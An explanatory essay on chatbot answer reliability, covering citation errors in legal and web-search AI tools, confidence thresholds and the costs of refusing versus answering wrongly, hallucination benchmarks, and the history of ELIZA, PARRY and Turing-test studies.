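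LexisNexis answered, in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, that it had never promised perfection, only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations, meaning that each link leads to a real document. The citation for the rule on searching cars would meet this standard, although the case contradicts the reply. The company also said it had released a new version since the test. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, most vendors have since stopped claiming to be free of hallucinations.

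Magesh and colleagues did not test lawyers on the same questions, but Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 compared AI tools with lawyers who answered 200 research questions without AI. The lawyers averaged 71% for accuracy, while three newer legal products and ChatGPT scored 79–81%. ChatGPT scored 80%, so the specialised tools had no clear advantage over it on this measure. The results do not include Westlaw or Lexis+ AI, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published.

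### Citations from ten models

General assistants that search the web now answer many of the questions people once typed into search engines. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity on 11,200 questions about subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, taken from 28 online communities. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, judge 761,495 citations. Its verdicts on a sample agreed well with human graders'.

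In 30.6% of the citations, the page did not support the sentence or the sentence seriously distorted what the page said. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but misreported its sources in 42.3%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misreported its sources in only 12.3% but chose unsuitable ones in 30.1%.

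The more citations a reply contains, the more likely it is to misreport at least one source. Claude Sonnet misreported its source in 13.1% of citations but used nearly 13 citations per reply, so 62.9% of its replies contained at least one such error. The answer may still be right even when the citations are wrong. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, most of which did not support what the models wrote.

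Seo and colleagues found that models from the same company had similar scores, and they attributed most of the differences between companies to their search systems. That explanation is plausible for the choice of sources but less certain for accuracy, because a company's models also share training methods. Within one company, the model that writes the reply can make a large difference to accuracy. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, misreported 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary model. Their shares of unsuitable sources differed by no more than two percentage points.

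### Finding the page and still getting it wrong

Researchers can test the writing separately from the search by making sure that the right page is always among the results. Walters and colleagues did this with 223 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's latest financial figures. Each model got the same ten search results and could open any of them. The table shows four of the seven configurations tested. The accuracy column covers open questions, excluding those the model declined to answer, and the other columns cover all question types.

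| Model | Accurate | Opened no page | Cited page contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

Searching clearly helps, since Luna got only 23.3% of the open questions right from memory. But the errors that remained with search occurred even though the model could have opened the right page. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Weaker models such as qwen3-8b also open fewer pages, which may explain part of this gap. With its normal web search, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases, far more often than in the controlled test.

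The figures in the last column are much lower than the 30.6% in Seo and colleagues' study, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted the answer, while Seo and colleagues also counted citations to pages that did not contain the claim. Questions with a single short answer also leave less room for error than requests for advice. The same chatbot could therefore have a measured error rate of 1% or 30%, depending on what counts as an error and which questions are asked.

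In a further test, the researchers put the right page directly into the prompt. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, without opening a page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The much smaller qwen3-8b made 16 errors in 49 claims when it had to find the page, and still made 8 when the page was in the prompt.

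Walters and colleagues looked inside three models to see how this happens. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word is most likely at each layer. In one example, the prompt included a claim that the footballer Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle and a page that named his new club, Barcelona. When qwen3-8b failed on questions like this, the page had influenced its computation, but not enough to change its answer. The new club was ahead of the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the end.

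Newer models do not necessarily cite more accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. A buyer therefore has to test the whole system with its own documents and the model it will run.

### Printing an approved answer when one fits

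Developers can keep some of the older designs' control by letting the model write only when necessary. In one arrangement, the chatbot first compares the question with a list of approved answers and prints the best match verbatim if it is close enough. Otherwise, it uses RAG. A shop can prepare approved answers to its most common or most sensitive questions, such as those about refunds and safety, and leave unusual ones to the model.

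The shop then has to choose the minimum score for a match, and a customer who asks about returning a kettle they have *not* used may still get the approved answer about used ones. A language model can help by choosing an answer instead of writing one. It reads the question and the best few stored pairs and returns the number of the pair that fits, or zero if none does, and the program prints the corresponding answer. The model can still choose the wrong pair, but it cannot promise a refund that no one approved. The shop also has to update its approved answers whenever it changes its documents, or the chatbot's fixed and generated replies will contradict each other, for example about the return period.

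AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the risks of AI, has a chatbot that combines generated answers with answers written by people. According to the site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot searches a selected set of articles and blog posts, has a language model summarise the relevant extracts, and shows the summary with links. The page warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up. *AI Safety Chatbot*, a post by the chatbot's makers, explains that the model always writes the first answer. The chatbot then suggests further questions to which people have written answers, and shows those answers on a darker background, which lets readers tell them from generated text. Readers still get a generated answer first, even if someone has already answered their question.

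### Quoting and checking

A chatbot can also quote its passages instead of paraphrasing them. The customer with the kettle would read "Without a receipt, we can exchange the item or give you a credit note", with a link to the policy. An ordinary program can check that these exact words are on the page, without a second model to judge their meaning. *ResearchQA* (2026), a test of question answering on scientific papers, uses such a check to catch made-up quotations separately from bad answers. But the customer has to do some of the work, such as reading a second quotation about the 30-day limit and working out that three weeks is within it.

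An exact quotation can still mislead readers. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a court decision that discussed it. The court had struck the law down, but quoting the law from that decision would still have passed a check for exact wording.

If the model paraphrases, a second model, or the same one with new instructions, can check whether the cited passage supports each claim in the reply. The program then deletes unsupported claims or has the model rewrite them. One version, Citation-Enhanced Generation, repeats the rewriting until a source backs every sentence, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). In the kettle example, the check should pass "three weeks is within the 30-day limit" and reject "you will get a refund".

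Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims lack support, and that a checker rejects 80 of these along with 45 of the 900 supported claims. Of the 875 claims that remain, 20, or 2.3%, are unsupported. If errors are independent, the chance that a five-claim reply contains at least one unsupported claim falls from 41% to 11%. In practice, a checker similar to the model that wrote the reply may miss the same errors. Walters and colleagues guarded against this when they graded citations. Their grading model had to point to exact words on the page to pass a citation, and a person had to confirm every verdict that a citation was bad.

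The program also has to handle claims that fail the check. LexisNexis leaves the link off a citation it cannot verify, which helps lawyers who know what a missing link means. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first and added citations afterwards, leaving out overruled cases. They found uncited statements that came from such cases, so the check may have kept the error while removing the citation that could have alerted a lawyer to it.

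Claim checking cannot detect an error in the stored content, such as an outdated return period. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers of legal tools should also check whether the source has authority for the claim, given the place, date and court. The cited passage often lacks this information, so someone has to record it when adding the document to the store and update it when the law changes.

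## What the program does when it has no answer

A claim checker can delete an unsupported sentence but cannot supply the missing answer. Suppose the customer with the kettle asks, "I bought it in York. Can I take it back to your Leeds branch?", and nobody at the shop has written down a rule about returns to other branches. No design can answer this reliably, but designs differ in whether the program detects the gap and what it then tells the customer.

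### Covering the gap

When a message contains no keyword, ELIZA replies with a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". These remarks suit any message, so the user cannot tell that the program found nothing to match.

A.L.I.C.E. used its last-resort pattern, the lone `*`, for the same purpose. Wallace attached a long list of "pickup lines" to it, including "What's your sign?" and "Do you prefer books or TV?", and the program printed one at random. These lines lead the conversation back to subjects for which A.L.I.C.E. has replies. Wallace compared the method to a politician who answers any question about schools with a memorised statement on education. As a teenager with no interest in sport, he had similarly replied "No, who won?" when anyone asked whether he had seen the game.

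Wallace also tested about 40 pickup lines as openings and measured how long people kept talking. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations and "What do you think caused World War I?" led to the shortest. Conversation length is a sensible measure for small talk, but on a shop's website a long conversation may mean that the customer still has no answer.

In one narrow case, A.L.I.C.E. could identify the fact it lacked. It stored whom "he" referred to in a variable that started as "unknown", and one of Wallace's sample categories replies "I don't know who he is" while that value is unchanged. This works because an author created a variable for the missing fact. But when a message reaches the lone `*`, the program has established only that no other pattern matched.

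NPCEditor, the software behind Sergeant Blackwell and the interviews with Pinchas Gutter, gives a stored answer only if its score passes a threshold. Leuski and Traum set this threshold automatically by testing different values on a random part of the sample questions. If no answer passes, the character gives an "off-topic" line, such as "Say this again?" or "I do not know anything about it". After several of these in a row, it suggests a subject, for example "Why don't you ask me about my technology?" Asking the visitor to repeat the question, as the first off-topic line does, helps if the speech recogniser misheard it but wastes time if the character has no answer. The program cannot determine from a low score which of these has happened.

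Chatbots that sort messages into intents usually ask the customer to rephrase, then offer to pass the conversation to a member of staff after two or three failures. Requiring the top intent to reach a minimum share is an unreliable way to trigger this, because an off-topic message can still exceed the minimum. For example, a question about the weather might score −3 for "return an item" and −5 for both "lost receipt" and "track an order". All three scores are poor, but the formula for converting scores into shares gives "return an item" 79%, because the shares must add up to 100% and the other two intents fit even worse. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a catch-all intent trained on off-topic messages.

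A low share can also mean that two intents fit almost equally well. The original kettle message got 49% for "lost receipt" and 44% for "return an item". Asking "Is this about the receipt or about returning the item?" would be more useful than asking the customer to rephrase.

### Weizenbaum's case for admitting it

Weizenbaum argued against ELIZA's approach in the article that introduced it. He wrote that a listener shows understanding by drawing valid conclusions from what it is told, and that keeping a conversation going is much weaker evidence. To draw conclusions, a program has to store some of what the user types, and ELIZA discarded nearly all of it. The program also has to get the right information from the user, including corrections of its mistakes. Users will not correct a mistake they haven't noticed, and a reply like "I see" gives them no reason to explain anything. Weizenbaum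 concluded that a program like ELIZA would have to reveal its misunderstandings before it could become an effective way to communicate with a computer.

He also worried about people relying on computers. ELIZA showed how easily a program could give an impression of understanding, and perhaps of sound judgment. He saw "a certain danger" in this because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output.

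The successor to ELIZA that Weizenbaum proposed would show users what information it had and what it lacked. It would also build a profile of each user. If a man said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program might infer that he was widowed or divorced, though he could also be confused. Weizenbaum expected conversations with such a program to turn into arguments quite often.

A year later, Weizenbaum acknowledged that people also hide their misunderstandings, sometimes out of politeness, but wrote that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy". His new version of ELIZA was only partly successful at showing what it had misunderstood. It stated the assumption it needed about the ball, but left the user to find the mistyped German word.

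The argument is strongest when the user has the missing information. A customer can reword a question or add that the kettle is faulty, but does not know the shop's rule on other branches. Admitting the gap still helps when the customer doesn't know the rule, because they can then ask someone else. The shop also needs to find out that a rule is missing, but it can do that without telling the customer. In A.L.I.C.E., for example, pickup lines hid the gaps from users, but the botmaster could see them in the logs.

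### Where to set the threshold

A program with a minimum score trades coverage, the share of questions it answers, against accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 1,000 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer. Of the 500 answers with a confidence of at least 90%, 475 are right. Of the 250 between 70% and 90%, 200 are right. Of the 250 below 70%, 100 are right. The shop can choose among three thresholds.

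| Minimum confidence | Right | Wrong | Refused | Coverage | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 775 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 675 | 75 | 250 | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 475 | 25 | 500 | 50% | 95% |

The best choice depends on what the mistakes cost. Let a wrong answer cost *W* and a refusal cost *R*, and let a right answer cost nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. The program should answer if this is less than the cost of refusing:

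(1 − *p*) × *W* < *R*, which means *p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *W*.

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. Suppose each refusal costs the shop £3, because a staff member has to reply instead. The table shows the total cost of the 1,000 questions for three possible costs of a wrong answer.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | No minimum | Minimum 70% | Minimum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
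| £4 | 25% | **£900** | £1,050 | £1,600 |
| £10 | 70% | £2,250 | **£1,500** | £1,750 |
| £30 | 90% | £6,750 | £3,000 | **£2,250** |

If a wrong answer costs £4, the chatbot should answer every question, even though more than a fifth of its answers will be wrong. If a wrong answer costs £100, the break-even confidence is 97%, but even the most confident group is only 95% accurate, so the shop should send every question to its staff, at a cost of £3,000. The shop may therefore want different thresholds for different subjects, such as a very high one for questions about electric shocks from a kettle and a low one for questions about its colours.

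The accuracy column alone is a poor guide to choosing the minimum. Raising the minimum from 70% to 90% improves accuracy from 90% to 95%, but the chatbot then refuses 250 more questions, 200 of which it would have answered correctly.

The same calculation can be applied to the tests of Pinchas Gutter's interviews, where declining 30% of questions instead of 20% reduced wrong clips from 16% to 10–11%. For every 100 questions, the stricter setting adds ten refusals, which replace five or six wrong clips and four or five appropriate ones. The stricter setting is worthwhile if a wrong clip is at least about 1.8 times as bad as a refusal. A museum could reasonably choose either setting, since some visitors enjoyed the clips that answered a different question.

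The formula requires *p* to be a probability, and a similarity score isn't one. A cosine of 0.58 doesn't mean that the match has a 58% chance of being right. A developer can estimate that chance by having someone check a few hundred past matches and count how many were right at each score level. Even then, a threshold cannot catch wrong matches with very high scores, such as the one for the unused kettle.

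### Passages that do not settle the question

A question-answer program scores a finished answer before printing it. In a RAG system, the search scores passages before the reply exists, mainly on whether they are about the same subject as the question. Three passages on returns will score well for the question about the Leeds branch, although none mentions branches. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may be able to answer from its training. A developer can prompt the model for a confidence score, but the model generates that score as text, and someone has to check it against known answers too.

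Another approach is to test whether the passages contain enough information for an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

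This definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a program can apply it while a customer is waiting. The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, then tested whether language models could reproduce the labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time. A text can be sufficient by this definition and still be wrong or out of date.

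On a set of difficult questions with hand-made labels, Joren and colleagues compared five models. The text was sufficient for 54.8% of the questions.

| Model | Sufficient text: declined | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
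| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models declined much more often when the text was insufficient, but they still answered 15% to 40% of those questions wrongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show why testers should include questions that the documents cannot answer. With sufficient text it was wrong only 3.2% of the time, the lowest error rate of the five, but with insufficient text its error rate was more than ten times as high. The set was small, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, and all the models date from 2024.

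Joren and colleagues also found that models decline less often when they receive documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any text at all may make a model more confident. Part of the drop is desirable, however, because retrieval is meant to let a model answer questions it would otherwise have to decline.

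Mistral 3 7B, a small model, shows both effects. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, giving it documents raised its share of right answers from 6.6% to 28.8% and lowered its share of refusals from 29.8% to 11.8%. Its share of wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. The model may have correctly answered most of the questions it had previously declined.

### Teaching a model to decline

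One possible remedy is to train the model on examples of declining to answer. The team took 2,000 training questions from Musique, changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of them, and trained Mistral on the result. The model then declined even less often than before, in 1–2% of cases, and was wrong in about 75%. Choosing the 400 only from questions with insufficient text made almost no difference. Training on the original answers alone had eliminated refusals, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but far too little to offset the other 1,600.

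Joren and colleagues had more success with a separate program that decides whether to show the model's answer. It uses the model's own estimate of its confidence and a yes-or-no judgment, from another model, on whether the text is sufficient. It combines the two in a formula of this kind:

probability that the answer is wrong = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* × confidence − *c* × sufficient)),

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the program learns *a*, *b* and *c* from answers that are known to be right or wrong. Suppose it has learned 2, 3 and 1.5, and the model reports a confidence of 0.8. With sufficient text, the probability of a wrong answer is 13%. With insufficient text, it is 40%. If a wrong answer costs the shop £10 and a refusal £3, the program should accept a risk of up to 30%, so it shows the first answer and withholds the second.

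This method improved accuracy over using confidence alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. Among the questions answered, accuracy rose by more than 10% for Gemma 27B when the program was at its most selective, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where it answered only 18.4% of questions correctly to begin with. The method also needs a second model to read the passages for every question. The one the team used had 24 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Mistral.

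Joren and colleagues advise against the simpler rule of refusing whenever the text is insufficient, because the leading models still gave right answers in 35–62% of such cases by their count. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases the text filled in one missing fact, or the model had learned the whole answer in training.

This objection is much weaker for a shop. The high figures come from public sets of questions, mostly about facts that a model could have learned from the web. On the difficult set in the table above, the models correctly answered only 8–23% of questions with insufficient text. A model can't have learned an unwritten rule about the Leeds branch, and even a correct guess would leave the customer with nothing to show the staff there. A sensible default for a chatbot that speaks for an organisation is to refuse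 when the documents do not answer the question.

### How often models guess from memory

More recent figures are available for models that answer without any documents. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test by a firm that compares AI models. It asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and the model may decline. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

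hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it cannot answer correctly. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

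The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can estimate from the published figures how two of the best models divided their answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

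Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors. If we count partial answers as refusals, Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as a refusal, with both measured against a right answer. Carbon leads 54 to 46 on the net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for a refusal. This treats a wrong answer as twice as bad as a refusal, because it scores two points less than a right answer and a refusal scores one point less. The break-even confidence, above which a model gains by answering, is therefore 50%. It is 0% on an ordinary test that counts only right answers, so a model gains by guessing every time.

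A low hallucination rate does not make a model useful. Argon had the lowest rate but was not among the top three for net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* addresses this by giving right answers a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

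Companies also measure hallucination in different ways. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later that day. Both figures are far below 51%. The rate can depend heavily on the choice of questions and on the denominator. On the Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1's wrong answers are 22% of all its answers but 69% of those that were not right.

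Models have improved a lot on this test in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A few days later, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a positive score. Carbon scored 54 on a newer version that omits questions that had become too easy, so comparing the two scores understates the progress.

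These results do not show how the same models would behave in a shop's chatbot, because the test supplies no documents. A model that declines when it can't answer from memory may still answer when it receives three passages on roughly the right subject, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in 2024. A shop can test for this by taking 100 questions that its documents answer, removing the passages that contain the answers, and counting how often the chatbot still answers instead of declining.

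### The case against refusing

A chatbot can avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question, but nobody would have a reason to use it. Ask Practical Law AI gave the testers incomplete answers most of the time. Lawyers who get similar results may go back to a general chatbot, which hallucinated more often in the same study.

The break-even formula can take this into account. The cost of a refusal depends on where the user goes next. Suppose the next source is right with probability *q*, and that consulting it takes effort worth *h*. A wrong answer there also costs *W*, so a refusal costs *R* = *h* + (1 − *q*) × *W*. Putting this into the formula gives a new break-even confidence:

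*p* > *q* − *h* ÷ *W*.

The chatbot should answer unless the user's next source is enough more reliable to justify the trouble of going there. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user £30 (*W*) and going to the next source costs £3 (*h*). The chatbot can then be up to *h*/*W*, or 10 percentage points, less reliable than that source. During opening hours, the user can ask a member of staff who is right 98% of the time, so the chatbot needs a confidence of 88%. On a Sunday night, the alternative may be an online forum that is right 60% of the time, so the chatbot needs only 50%.

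This is a serious argument for medical and legal questions, where many people have no expert to ask, but it is less convincing for questions about a company's own rules. Customers have good reason to trust a shop's chatbot more than a stranger on a forum about that shop's rules, so they are more likely to act on the chatbot's mistakes. The shop may also be responsible for what its chatbot tells people, but it isn't responsible for the forum. Both make *W* higher for the chatbot's errors than for the forum's, which raises the break-even confidence again.

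A RAG system can often answer part of a question when it can't answer all of it. If the customer also wants to know whether three weeks is too late, the chatbot can reply that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, that its documents don't cover returns to other branches, and that the Leeds branch can confirm by phone. This reply shows the customer what the program can and can't answer, as Weizenbaum wanted. To write it, the model has to check each part of the question against the passages separately, because they may contain enough information for one part but not the other.

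## Why people believe the replies

A reply that covers a gap works only if the user accepts it, and Weizenbaum gave an example of how readily people do in his 1967 article. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum thought this showed how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding.

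In his view, users create much of that illusion by assuming there is a reason behind each reply, as with the psychiatrist's remark about boats. A puzzling reply may even improve their opinion of the speaker, because they have to think of a cleverer reason for it. But if the reasons become too far-fetched or contradict one another, users may decide the speaker is not so bright after all.

### The secretary and the "ELIZA effect"

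The story is weak evidence because it concerns one unnamed woman whose employer was watching her type. The article does not report what she typed or why she wanted him to leave. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. The article says new users of DOCTOR received instructions to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. If Weizenbaum gave the secretary the same instructions, she would have been following them by typing something personal.

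Weizenbaum drew a much larger conclusion in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Dillon's *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* quotes his claim that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had more than one person in mind, since he wrote that he had been startled by how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that he saw the reaction as a symptom of modern life, in which people felt like cogs in a machine and were desperate enough for connection to put aside their judgment. The secretary's request is not enough evidence for that claim about a whole society.

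Later writers have added to the story. In Weizenbaum's 1967 account, the secretary knew that she was talking to a machine. Gleick writes in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a 2026 book review, that she "knew perfectly well how ELIZA worked", which Weizenbaum never wrote. Dillon objects that Weizenbaum's model of a naive user is a woman in a subordinate job, and that he encouraged the reaction he warned about by giving his program a human name. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam said in a podcast interview that he had missed the human need behind the secretary's request.

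The term "ELIZA effect" was appearing in online forums by 1991, and programmers used it loosely. The Jargon File, a glossary of hackers' slang, defines it as the tendency to attach associations from past experience to a term, such as feeling that the symbol + naturally means addition. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave "ELIZA effect" its usual meaning, which Dillon quotes as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together.

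Hofstadter admitted that AI researchers, including himself, like to describe their programs ambiguously enough for readers to draw flattering conclusions. Dillon therefore argues that the effect is deliberate hype. That may well explain people's beliefs about programs they have only read about, but it hardly explains the reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel worked with ELIZA and a related program called LYRIC from 1967 to 1969. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues use his research in *Machine Down* (2023) to argue against treating users' behaviour as a misperception. In their account, an exchange with ELIZA succeeds because users apply the same social practices that make any conversation work. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, similarly observed in *The Second Self* (1984) that some people tried to expose ELIZA as a mere machine,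 but many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it. A user who does this is helping the program and may have no false beliefs about it.

### How psychiatrists read PARRY

Weizenbaum proposed experiments on belief but never ran them. Colby ran some with PARRY, his simulation of a paranoid man. Eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed as paranoid. Half of them interviewed PARRY first. The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages, but Colby's team told them only afterwards that one of the patients might be a program. After each reply, they rated how paranoid it was from 0 to 9 and gave their reasons aloud.

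Some of these comments appear in *Validation*, Colby's draft chapter, and closely match Weizenbaum's explanation. When one psychiatrist asked PARRY why it had mentioned the underworld, it asked what information he had on the underworld. He called this evasiveness "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. When PARRY complained that the police don't do their job, he remarked that he had heard this from a number of patients. When he asked "How do you mean?" and got the meaningless reply "Shouldn't I be?", he blamed himself for PARRY's failure to understand, commenting that his question hadn't worked too well.

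The set-up also helped PARRY. An assistant, Sylvia Weber, corrected spelling mistakes in the psychiatrists' messages before the program received them. Only three human patients took part, one of them six times, and their replies could be puzzling too. One told his interviewer that "the number one guy" always has four and five letters in his last name. A program that often misses the point stands out less next to such patients than it would next to a shop assistant.

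Colby then sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, and 33 returned ratings. Including the interviewers, 41 psychiatrists compared PARRY with a patient. Fifteen rated PARRY as more paranoid, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and six gave them the same score. Transcripts from patients who were not paranoid got ratings of almost zero, so the psychiatrists were not calling everyone paranoid.

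Colby took the near-even split as support for his simulation. But he had used two versions of PARRY, a strong one whose fear and anger rose quickly and a weak one that was merely suspicious. The psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid. The near-even split is therefore partly an average of two versions that differed from the patients in opposite directions.

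### Which one is the machine?

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) asked new judges to pick out the program, which none of the earlier psychiatrists had to do. They mailed pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists. Later they repeated the test with a program that printed PARRY's sentences at random, whatever the interviewer had typed.

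| Judges | Program in the transcript | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | Random sentences from PARRY | 69 | 34 (49%) |

Guessing would give 50%, so neither group showed any ability to identify the program. But the samples were small. With 41 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66.5%, so psychiatrists in general might be right almost two times out of three. The judges also had to rely on someone else's questions. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing interviewed it themselves, because its command of language and stock of concepts were too limited.

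Colby thought that asking judges to identify the program was of little use, and had done so partly to satisfy curious colleagues in AI. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, explain that a team wants to know how to improve its program. If the judges cannot identify the program, the team does not learn what is still wrong with it, and if they can, the team still has to work out what gave it away. The result with random sentences was a stronger objection, and Colby concluded that a test such a poor program can pass is probably weak.

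Colby and Hilf therefore asked psychiatrists to rate each reply for specific qualities. There were 12 qualities, and each judge rated four. On the 0–9 scale, PARRY scored about 1.5 points higher than the patients for failing to understand language. The judges also rated it as angrier (3.0 against 2.0) and less delusional (1.5 against 3.1). The team used these differences to decide what to improve, starting with its understanding of language.

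The judges found the random program more bizarre than PARRY and its thinking more disordered, but their ratings of how badly the two programs failed to understand language did not differ to a statistically significant degree. There were so few judges that a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that much of PARRY's effect came from its sentences, which people had written to sound like a suspicious man and which still did so in the wrong order.

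### A prize for evasion

In 1991, the businessman Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize, the contest that A.L.I.C.E. later won three times. Judges exchanged messages with both programs and people. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the first contest, in which each program was limited to one subject. The winner's subject was "whimsical conversation", which made almost any reply acceptable.

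Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, later complained in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) that contestants relied on jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts and hardly ever gave a direct answer. He preferred questions with one right answer that a program cannot dodge, such as this one: if Joan thanked Susan for the help she had given, who had given the help? His criticism is fair, because many of the tricks that worked in the contest were fallbacks, such as changing the subject. A judge with a few minutes for small talk had little reason to penalise them.

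### ELIZA against language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run larger tests with ELIZA as a baseline. In *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023) and a 2024 follow-up, each judge exchanged messages with one partner and decided whether it was a person or a program. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges talked to a person and a program side by side and had to decide which was the person. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones returned to Colby's method of showing transcripts to people who had not taken part in the conversations, and collected 2,500 judgments from 50 readers.

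The table shows how often judges took each partner for a human.

| Test | ELIZA | Language models | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 27% | GPT-3.5 14%, GPT-4 41% | 63% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
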